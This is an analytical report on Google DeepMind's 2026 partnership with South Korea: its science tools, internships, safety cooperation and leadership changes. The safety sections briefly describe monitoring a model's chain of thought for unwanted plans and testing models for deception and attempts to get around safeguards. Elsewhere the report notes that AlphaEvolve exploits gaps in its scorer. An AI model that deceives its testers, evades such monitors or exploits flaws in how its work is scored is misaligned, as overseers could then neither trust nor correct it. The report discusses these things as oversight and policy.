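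| System | What goes in | What comes out | Use proposed for Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA, plus other molecules | A 3D structure with confidence scores | Faster structure predictions, which the company "will explore" |
| AlphaGenome | A long stretch of DNA | Predicted gene activity along it | Genome biology and disease research, with no specific Korean project |
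| AlphaEvolve | A starting program and a way to score it | A program with a better score | Drug discovery and energy, where the company saw early examples |
| AI co-scientist | A research goal in plain language | Ranked hypotheses and experiment plans | "Joint research exploration" and technical advice for the ministry's AI scientist project |
| WeatherNext | Two recent states of the atmosphere | Many possible forecasts, up to 15 days ahead | Extreme weather and renewable power on grids, which the company "will explore" |

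Press reports made some of this sound firmer than the company's English text does. The Asia Business Daily, for example, wrote that Google intends to use AlphaEvolve to improve the chances of developing new drugs.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from its amino acid sequence. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. This matters for drug discovery because many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein.

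A researcher enters the sequences and a text description of any small molecule. The system compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together, they probably sit close together in the folded protein. A neural network then builds a description of how each pair of parts relates. The system next places the atoms at random and removes the randomness step by step to produce a structure, as an image generator turns noise into a picture. It normally produces 25 candidates and picks the one with the highest confidence score.

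Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, using a version that had not seen those structures in training. They counted a prediction as correct if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat Vina, a standard program for this task, even though Vina used information from the solved structures that would not be available in real use. On RNA, which Google DeepMind's Korean proposal also covers, AlphaFold 3 fell short of the best entry in a 2022 competition, though that entry had help from human experts.

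In 4.4% of cases in the 428-protein test, AlphaFold 3 got the molecule's handedness wrong, predicting a form that differs from the real one as a left hand does from a right, which can be a serious mistake in a drug. It also sometimes predicts structure in regions that have none, though it usually marks them as low-confidence. Its predictions are static, although proteins move. One family of proteins stays open until a molecule binds to them, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape with or without the molecule.

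Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, run the free AlphaFold Database. Its sixth version held more than 241 million predicted structures, according to the institute's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

### AlphaGenome

More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the DNA that codes for proteins. These variants can still cause disease by changing when a gene is active or how a cell processes the gene's output. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) explained in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that AlphaGenome predicts these effects.

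The model takes in a million letters of DNA and produces 5,930 "tracks" for a human sequence. Each track gives values at positions along the DNA, such as how much RNA a certain type of cell makes from each position. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal and altered sequences and compares the tracks. This takes less than a second on a single high-end chip.

One test case was a mutation, found in a type of leukaemia, that adds two letters of DNA 7,500 letters away from a cancer gene called TAL1. AlphaGenome predicted that the mutation would make TAL1 more active and that the DNA around the mutation would take on the chemical marks of a new "on" switch. Earlier laboratory work had found both effects.

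AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests of this kind. The gain is clearest in predicting whether a variant turns a gene up or down. With the threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, AlphaGenome gave an answer for 41% of known variants, more than double the 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model, but still left most variants without a reliable answer.

The model covers only humans and mice. It has trouble with switches more than 100,000 letters from their gene, and with differences between tissues. Avsec and colleagues had not tested it on the genomes of individual people, a known weakness of such models, so a Korean hospital could not simply use it to diagnose patients. It also predicts what happens inside a cell, which is several steps away from whether someone falls ill. Researchers are already using it within these limits. *Multi-layered functional genomics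 prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* applied it to five variants linked to an inflammatory disease of the spine, after other methods had narrowed the list.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. Gemini proposes changes, an automatic scorer tests them, and the system makes further changes to the better programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's best-known result, a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers (matrices) using fewer multiplications.

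The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications rather than eight, and using it twice over gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the four-by-four case. For 56 years nobody found a method of this kind with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve searched for one as follows:

1. The researchers supplied a simple program that looks for multiplication methods by starting from random numbers and adjusting them to reduce the error. They also supplied the scorer.
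2. AlphaEvolve took a program from its database, added a few others as inspiration, and put them into a prompt for Gemini.
3. Gemini wrote edits. Among other changes, it cut the size of the random starting numbers to a fifth, added noise to help the search explore, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values.
4. The scorer ran the edited program from many random starting points. It rounded the results to whole or half numbers, to make sure the method was exact, and recorded the fewest multiplications found and how often the program reached that number.
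5. The program went back into the database with its score, and the loop began again.

After 15 rounds of successful changes, the program found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 in Strassen's method. The saving compounds because the method also works on blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it works at five levels and uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

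In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the new method had much practical value. It uses complex numbers, which have two parts, and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the method could therefore need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications, more than Strassen's 49. Davis was more impressed by the savings in Google's own operations, including a 1% cut in the time needed to train Gemini. Out of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known answer for about 20% and matched it for 75%.

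The scorer is also the system's main limitation. Novikov and colleagues ruled out tasks that need manual experiments, because the loop has to test thousands of programs automatically. This limits its use in drug discovery. AlphaEvolve could speed up a simulation of how a molecule behaves, as Google Cloud suggests to pharmaceutical companies, but it can't test whether the molecule works in a patient. Energy looks more promising, because a computer can take a plan for balancing a power grid and score it in a simulation within seconds.

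Davis also complained in June 2025 that nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, and that there was "zero evidence" of its value to science beyond mathematics. Google has since offered the system to cloud customers. Google DeepMind said in its Korean announcement that examples beyond mathematics were emerging in drug discovery and energy, but it named none.

### AI co-scientist

AI co-scientist produces ideas for experiments. A scientist types in a research goal, and a supervising program divides the work among several copies of Gemini with different instructions. Some propose hypotheses, and others criticise those hypotheses and search the literature. Another copy compares the hypotheses in simulated debates and rates each one using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Others combine and rewrite the leading ideas, which are debated and rated again. The scientist can step in at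 any point.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 of the system's top suggestions and chose five to test. Three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of those three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients.

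The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues presented this 18-fold gap as a sign that some dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. But in two of the four leukaemia lines they tested, halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than in the control cells, so KIRA6 is at best a lead for some forms of the disease.

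In another test, the system took two days to propose an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation through experiments but had not yet published it.

In a blind comparison on 11 research goals, experts ranked AI co-scientist's answers against those of three ordinary language models. AI co-scientist came first, but its average rank was 2.36 out of four, where chance would give 2.5. The rising Elo ratings that Gottweis and colleagues reported are even weaker evidence that it outperforms ordinary models, because the system generates those ratings itself.

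*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the leukaemia work supports only a narrow claim, that the system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". That seems right. Human experts guided the work in all three of the system's biomedical tests, which is some way from K-Moonshot's goal of an AI system that makes discoveries on its own. Google DeepMind's offer to advise on how "best to integrate the system" is more modest than that goal, but probably more useful to a laboratory in the near term.

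### WeatherNext

WeatherNext is a family of weather forecasting models that learn from decades of past weather, whereas conventional forecasts are made by solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a WeatherNext model called FGN and compares it with GenCast, an earlier model that Google runs under the name WeatherNext Gen.

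FGN takes in the state of the global atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels. It predicts the state six hours later, feeds that prediction back in, and repeats this 60 times to reach 15 days. Because nobody can know the weather exactly, it adds a small set of random numbers at each step and runs the forecast many times. If a typhoon hits Busan in 40 of 56 runs, the forecast probability is about 70%.

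The training rewards the model for representing its uncertainty accurately. The model makes two random forecasts for each place, and the penalty is zero if the true value falls between them. Otherwise, the penalty is the distance to the nearer forecast. With forecasts of 20°C and 24°C, the penalty is zero if the true temperature is 23°C and three points if it is 27°C. Always using a very wide range doesn't help, because both forecasts are drawn at random from that range and will often be close together and far from the true value.

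FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of measures, by 6.5% on average, and produced forecasts eight times faster. Its three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone paths were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. An extra day's warning would be valuable in Korea, where typhoons hit regularly.

The model is less suited to forecasting heavy rain. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they did not trust the data available for checking it. The model also works on a grid whose squares, at Korea's latitude, are about as large as the whole of Seoul, so it can't show which district will flood. They also found faint honeycomb patterns in some forecasts, and had to retrain one version that became unstable. Power grid operators mainly need good forecasts of wind and sunshine. The operational version of GenCast already predicts wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a large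 turbine, so forecasting for power grids is a realistic use.

### The named partners

Google DeepMind did not say where the three AI Bio Innovation Hubs are or what each one studies, but their name suggests that AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and AI co-scientist would suit them best. The hubs are on an open-ended list of first partners, along with Seoul National University and KAIST. The list includes no weather service or electricity company, so the proposals for using two of the five systems in energy or weather look less developed than the ones in biology.

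Seoul National University has the clearest record of working with the company. Its Steinegger Lab helped develop the method behind a 2026 expansion of the AlphaFold Database, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. The chipmaker Nvidia supplied computing for the project. The update covers proteins that work in pairs. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* shows why this is useful with the example of a slime mould protein that looked shapeless as a single copy but formed a stable structure when two copies wrapped around each other. Through this project, Korean scientists contributed to Google DeepMind's work as well as using its tools, before the campus existed.

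KAIST's role is less specific, and Google DeepMind has not named a project there.

### What a campus adds to online access

Google DeepMind says more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold, which they could do without a campus in Gangnam. EMBL, the European laboratory that hosts the database, puts the worldwide total at 3.4 million, so Korea has about 2.5% of the users and roughly 0.6% of the world's population. Google DeepMind did not explain how it counts users, and it may count someone who looked up one protein the same as a daily user.

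Most of the other systems are online too. AlphaGenome runs as a hosted service, cloud customers can use AlphaEvolve, and Google publishes WeatherNext Gen forecasts through its data services. However, some online access is limited. In 2025 the free AlphaFold 3 website allowed 30 predictions a day, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. That is enough for most purposes, but Abramson and colleagues found that predictions for antibodies, an important class of drugs, kept improving up to 1,000 runs. If each run counted as one prediction, 1,000 runs would take more than a month on the website. Korean researchers could get around this limit with more computing power, which doesn't require a campus.

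The better argument for a campus is that some of these systems are hard to use well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent "significant effort over many months" working out how to specify their problems. They often discovered a missing constraint only when the system exploited it or went in the wrong direction. Davis had raised a similar worry about AlphaEvolve's many settings. A week working with an experienced Google engineer might save a Korean chemist much of that time, provided that Google sends the experts Kim Yong-beom asked for. AlphaFold requires far less of this help, so its 85,000 users are a poor guide to how many people would benefit from the campus.

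### The offer to American laboratories

Google DeepMind made the United States a firmer offer on access, though without a campus. Under the White House's Genesis Mission, it promised scientists at all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories "accelerated access" to its AI systems. Kohli and Lue wrote in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* that access would start the same day with AI co-scientist and extend to AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext in early 2026. They did not list AlphaFold, presumably because the laboratories could already use it.

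Korea's announcement came after that schedule and covers the same four systems plus AlphaFold, but it sets no dates and doesn't say which scientists will get access. The American text is also more tailored to its partner, an energy department. Kohli and Lue suggested extending AlphaGenome to plants to help develop biofuels. Joint research is tentative in both countries, though. Google DeepMind was only "exploring" projects with the American laboratories on fusion, materials and earth science.

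Google's promises to American government scientists are so far much clearer than its promises to Korean ones. Access to software is easy to promise and measure, but Korea might still get more out of its arrangement in the end, because the campus could bring Korean scientists into regular contact with the people who build that software.

### Dependence and research data

Relying on Google's systems risks the technological dependence that President Lee warned about. A laboratory that builds its work around a hosted model can lose access if Google raises the price, cuts the daily allowance or closes the service. Google also decides who gets new systems first. AlphaEvolve was available only inside the company for a while after Google announced it.

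One reply is that substitutes exist, though their quality varies. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three more open-source systems inspired by the same idea. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were competitive with AI co-scientist while using much less computing. A laboratory could replace either system without great loss. It would have lost more by giving up AlphaFold 3 in 2024, when the model was far ahead of its rivals at predicting how drugs attach to proteins.

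Google also doesn't have sole control over some of the most useful output. The AlphaFold Database is a joint project with EMBL, a public European institution. When the partners renewed it in October 2025, a Google DeepMind manager quoted by EMBL said that researchers would "continue to have open access" to its predictions. That doesn't guarantee access to the next model, but it would be hard to take back structures that scientists have already downloaded.

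The systems also differ in how much sensitive information users have to share. WeatherNext uses weather records that Google already has. With AlphaGenome, a researcher can often enter a standard human sequence with one letter changed instead of sending a patient's whole genome. AI co-scientist is the most sensitive of the five, because a good research goal may contain an unpublished idea, and a startup's may contain its whole business plan. AlphaEvolve is nearly as sensitive, because its scorer has to specify exactly what the user is trying to achieve.

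Google could meet most of these concerns with a contract that keeps Korean inputs out of its training data and leaves the results with the scientists who produced them. Neither Google nor the ministry published such terms in April. Korean negotiators could ask for a separate contract on personal data like the one Britain's agreement requires, ideally one that also covers unpublished research.

The ministry's plan to use private companies' technology while developing Korean systems is sensible, but the two aims could conflict. Scientists who get used to good tools from Google will have less reason to put up with early Korean versions, and those versions will improve more slowly without users. Advice from Google DeepMind on the AI scientist project could help Korean developers catch up or lead them to build their project around Google's system. Much depends on whether the ministry keeps other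 suppliers involved, as the US Department of Energy did when it announced Genesis Mission agreements with 24 organisations.

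## Internships, training and cooperation on AI safety

Google's offers to train people were vaguer than its offers of software. Kim and Jin reported that on 27 April Hassabis said he hoped to help train the next generation "through internships at our AI hub and other training programmes". In its written announcement that day, Google DeepMind said only that it was "exploring internship opportunities for Korean students", and the science ministry was equally cautious.

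### Internships for Korean students

It is unclear where the interns would work. Hassabis almost certainly meant the Seoul campus by "our AI hub", and Kim Yong-beom also expected some interns there. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry wanted Koreans to experience Google DeepMind's research environment "firsthand", which would be easier in London. An intern in Gangnam could live at home and stay close to a Korean university but would need a supervisor, so internships in Seoul depend partly on whether Google sends the ten or more researchers.

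Google DeepMind already hires interns through open competition. They are paid, are often doctoral students, and spend a few months on a research team working on a project under one of its scientists. A Korean programme would add to this if it reserved places for Koreans, accepted younger students or let interns work in Seoul.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor the ministry appears to have published the number of places, pay, location or application date for a programme for Koreans. They may still plan to run one, since the campus was not due until the end of the year and applications for a summer 2027 programme could reasonably open in early 2027.

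Google DeepMind supports a British scheme, Research Ready, with much clearer terms. It offers up to 120 paid research placements each summer to undergraduates from disadvantaged backgrounds, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, one of its partners. The APRIL AI Hub, a British research centre that runs some of the placements, gave their length as eight weeks in *Google DeepMind Research Ready Internship Scheme 2026* (2026). Students had to apply by 17 March and would hear back by 13 April. Google could fund similar placements at Seoul National University or KAIST without first moving its own staff to Korea.

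The science ministry has also set out such terms before. In *2024년 미국 카네기멜론대 AI 집중 교육 프로그램 파견교육생 모집* (2024), it invited about 30 people, mainly graduate students, to spend up to six months at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. They would take courses in subjects such as machine learning and then complete a team project. The ministry offered support worth about 55 million won (roughly $40,000), apparently per student, for tuition, flights and living costs.

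### The AI Essentials scholarships

The only figure in the training part of Google DeepMind's announcement is 50,000 scholarships for a course called AI Essentials. Google had already provided these, so they are not a result of the April agreement. The company described them as part of its commitment to "the region", so some may have gone to people outside Korea.

AI Essentials is an online course for beginners. It teaches people to use AI tools for everyday work, such as drafting and summarising, and to write clear instructions and check the answers for mistakes. Students can finish it in under ten hours and don't need to know how to program. Google DeepMind said the scholarships were meant to help job seekers gain "foundational skills".

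A research intern might spend months choosing a question, designing an experiment and working out why it failed, with regular advice from a supervisor. AI Essentials, by contrast, could help an office worker find a job, but it won't prepare anyone to build the AI scientist that K-Moonshot calls for. The course addresses President Lee's worry about unemployment more than the purpose of the campus. Even for job seekers, the total is a weak measure of success, because it doesn't show how many finished the course or found work.

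### Building skills and losing talent

Internships could strengthen Korean research or drain it of talent, depending largely on where the interns work afterwards. Researchers at a large AI laboratory have skills that are hard to learn from papers, such as running experiments on thousands of processors and recognising early when an experiment is going wrong. An intern who returns to KAIST can teach these skills to a whole research group, and will know whom to ask for help later.

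Google has supported Korean universities since 2015 with research grants, doctoral fellowships and a programme for visiting researchers, according to Google Korea. The company said its support had helped a KAIST team led by Hwang Sung-ju get results in neural architecture search, the use of software to design neural networks. Although this is Google's own account, it shows that the company can support research at a Korean university without the researchers having to leave.

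The case against the internships is that Google can watch students work for months and then offer the best of them jobs, probably at salaries that Korean universities can't match. Korea would then have paid for much of the education of researchers who work for Google. Korean companies want the same people. In December 2026 the game company Krafton was recruiting for the fifth round of a fellowship that offers undergraduates research scholarships, internships and projects with its AI researchers, as Jin Seong-woo (2026) reported in *크래프톤, AI 인재 양성 프로그램 'AI 펠로우십' 5기 모집*.

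In *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다*, Kim Kee-eung (2026) argued that a country can buy more computing power and data, but people won't stay unless they find the work challenging. He directs the National AI Research Hub, a consortium with science ministry funding that brings together 45 university laboratories and about 200 graduate researchers. The hub works with 19 senior professors from abroad and sends its students to foreign institutes and global companies. Kim therefore sees time abroad as one way for Korea to develop its own researchers.

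He has a stake in this argument, since he also called for consistent support for the hub, but it is mostly persuasive. Ambitious students can leave Korea without Google's help, so refusing internships wouldn't keep them. But if interns come back to less computing power and duller problems, many will probably leave again.

Even a small programme could matter, since twenty internships a year would equal a tenth of the hub's graduate researchers. The ministry would have to follow the interns for several years to judge whether the programme was good for Korea. Annual counts of people leaving the country aren't enough, because someone who spends three years in London and then returns looks like a loss at first. The ministry could also reduce the risk of interns staying abroad by choosing students who still have a Korean degree to finish, or by asking Google to take most of them in Seoul.

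### The Seoul summit commitments

Safety was the third part of the April agreement. Google DeepMind presented its planned work with the Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI) as following from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain. The first 16 companies to sign the commitments included Google, Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver.

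Each company promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from its most advanced models would be intolerable, and to publish a framework for staying below them. For example, a company might decide that a model must not give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. It would test for this ability and add safeguards if the model came close. If the safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

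The commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could both meet the commitments while accepting very different levels of risk. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the same month as the summit. The commitments apply to Google's models wherever it sells them, so they don't by themselves give Korea early access to a model or a say in its release.

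### Research with the Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean government set up AISI in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. Google DeepMind promised to work with it on "research and best practices". Besides the joint research on frameworks and safeguards, the ministry expected further discussions with AISI about how to test models. Neither side named a project or a model that AISI could examine.

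The UK AI Security Institute has a much more developed arrangement. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it announced a separate research memorandum that covers shared data, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. One of the first topics was how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs that the model is planning something its developers would not want, but this only works if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The two organisations had already worked together for two years, including on tests of advanced models.

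Some of the difference is because the Korean institute is younger. But Britain's institute has also been promised priority access to Google DeepMind's most capable models, and Korea's does not appear to have been. Without such access, the Korean institute can test only what ordinary customers can use. It could still do valuable work, such as checking whether safeguards are as effective in Korean as in English.

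Google DeepMind and AISI do not appear to have released a joint paper or test result by early December 2026. Seven months is a short time to finish a research project, but the two sides also do not appear to have announced a topic or the people responsible, which they had time to do.

The Asia Business Daily reported that at the signing Bae, the science minister, cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose hacking abilities had caused a scare, as a reason for working together. He said AI was "deeply penetrating areas such as hacking and security" and hoped to continue joint research with Google DeepMind on using it safely. According to DigitalToday (2026), he wanted this research to reduce the risks "when AI is used incorrectly".

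Under the agreement, Google DeepMind can help Korea design tests and strengthen its defences, but, as Bae's example shows, it can't give AISI access to a competitor's model. The ministry would need a separate arrangement with Anthropic to test Mythos before its release.

### The exchange on international rules

Lee and Hassabis had discussed the lack of international rules earlier that afternoon. Lee said the world needed more common principles or standards for the safe use of AI, according to Yi and to MLex's summary of the official statement. Hassabis agreed and said that competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China made rules hard to establish. He thought countries such as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore urgently needed to work together on a broader framework and on safety measures.

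Diplomacy Journal names the United States instead of the United Kingdom in that list. Yi's version is more likely to be right, because Hassabis had just described American rivalry with China as part of the problem. The Korean words for the two countries, *Miguk* and *Yeongguk*, also differ by only one syllable, so a translator could easily confuse them.

Hassabis also argued that all countries should share a minimum set of guardrails, starting at the design stage. He told Lee that as AI systems gained autonomy, it would be "absolutely essential that we have safety mechanisms that we can control", The Asia Business Daily reported.

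Britain, Korea and Singapore are a plausible group. Korea and Singapore had already begun to work together on AI. Kendall reported in *Korea and Singapore Forge AI Partnership* that their governments signed five memoranda and a joint declaration after a summit on 2 March. He wrote that the two countries presented themselves as "responsible middle powers". Britain has the most experience of testing models. Together the three countries could share test methods, publish results and refuse to buy systems that failed.

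However, they could not stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model elsewhere. All three also have partnerships with Google, which signed a new national agreement with Singapore on 20 May, according to *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). These partnerships could make technical help easier to get, but they also give the three a reason to avoid a public quarrel with a company whose models they would be testing. Neither Lee nor Hassabis appears to have followed up with a meeting date or a plan for a joint body.

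### Hassabis's call for an American standards body

By the summer, Hassabis was putting the United States first. In June he and other AI executives joined G7 leaders at a meeting that Lee also attended. The executives proposed a common system for setting standards, through which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supported the idea on condition that governments and civil society take part and that the results be enforceable.

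On 14 July Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

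The body would first choose benchmarks and define a "frontier" model as one that scored above certain thresholds. Developers of such models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some that developers had never seen and so could not train their models to pass. Once the system worked well, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

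Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the proposed watchdog to start work before the end of the year. He called the U.S. government's recent treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". The government had used an export-control order to freeze the company's strongest models overnight, and the two sides then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

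Other company leaders also wanted the US government to act. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. A week after the essay appeared, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for Hassabis's idea was growing.

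ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why companies outside the United States would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis offered them was access to the American market. That is a strong incentive for companies that sell there, but a weak one for developers that don't or that give their models away online. China had also called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

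Hassabis did not mention Korea, Britain or Singapore in the essay. His two proposals are compatible, since he hoped an American system would lead to shared international standards, but the July version gives the three countries a smaller initial role. He may have concluded that only the United States had enough power over the leading companies. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and Kim Mi-jung (2026) reported in *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편* that he gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind three weeks later. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the plan as a promise by Google.

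Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier thresholds, which would spare most Korean startups and universities. If a Korean company reached the frontier, as Lee's government hopes, it would have to pass tests written in the United States, and Hassabis did not propose a seat on the board for foreign governments. The Korean AISI could perhaps take part as one of the outside auditors he wanted to encourage. It would first need practice at testing frontier models, and Google DeepMind has not publicly promised it early access to any.

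## DeepMind's change of leadership and priorities in summer 2026

On 5 August 2026, 100 days after he met President Lee, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over. Several of Google's best-known researchers left that summer, and the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. No source appears to link these changes to the Seoul campus, so the consequences for Korea mostly have to be inferred.

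### The departures and the new management

Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper left for Anthropic the same week. Jumper had led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis. Both companies confirmed his move, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

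Jumper's job had changed before he left. Earlier in the year, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had joined "Code Strike", an internal group trying to improve Google's AI coding, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Hassabis announced the change in two memos to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai made Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis still heads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams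 for the Gemini app and developers.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Kim Mi-jung reported that the company plans to automate the whole research cycle, with AI designing an experiment, running it, analysing the results and using them to set up the next one. Google is an investor and supplies computing power. According to the Korean news site AIPost, Discovery Loop had 43 staff by December, and the founders had chosen them through about 400 interviews in cafés.

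Discovery Loop's aim is very close to K-Moonshot's AI scientist mission, so Korea could now look outside Google for some of this expertise. But Dean does not appear to have had a part in the April agreement. According to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), Dean also had few direct reports and did not run a major division. His departure probably matters much less for the campus than the change in Hassabis's job.

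### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

Kim Mi-jung told Korean readers on 6 August that Google had dissolved its Nobel-winning team and moved the staff to Gemini development, which is partly right. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the past year, and the company confirmed the moves. Some went to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time Google DeepMind authors had left the company.

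A spokesperson told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. If so, Google DeepMind began dispersing the team before it offered AlphaFold to Korea in April 2026, not after making a promise that depended on the team. But Korean officials may not have known this when they negotiated.

Most Korean users will probably not notice the break-up, because the public database and prediction server are still available and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that made AlphaFold famous, told Randolph that the break-up was "not surprising" because Google DeepMind had solved the problem it set itself.

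Moult added that some problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how proteins change shape. A Korean drug discovery group might have hoped to work on these in Seoul with the people who built the system. Some of them now work for Anthropic, and others for Isomorphic Labs, which has its own partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly.

Google DeepMind said the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities, according to ifeng Tech's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads its AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years the laboratory had given every project one concrete goal, as it did with protein folding. "The strategy has evolved," he said. The laboratory now also builds Gemini-based systems that help scientists with many kinds of problem and could eventually automate parts of their work.

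This could help some parts of K-Moonshot. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve are systems of this general kind, and the Korean ministry wanted advice on building an AI scientist. The researchers who moved to fusion and genomics are also working on subjects that interest the ministry. The change looks worse for Korean biologists who hoped for another specialised model as far ahead of its rivals as AlphaFold once was.

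### Google's reasons and the critics' reading

Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role and that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on engagements outside the company.

Neither memo attributed the changes to Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missing its planned June launch. According to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Alphabet gave no details of what had prompted the changes or why they happened at the same time. Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news.

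Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion after speaking to a dozen people familiar with the company, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*. The newspaper also thought the overhaul strengthened Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on AI.

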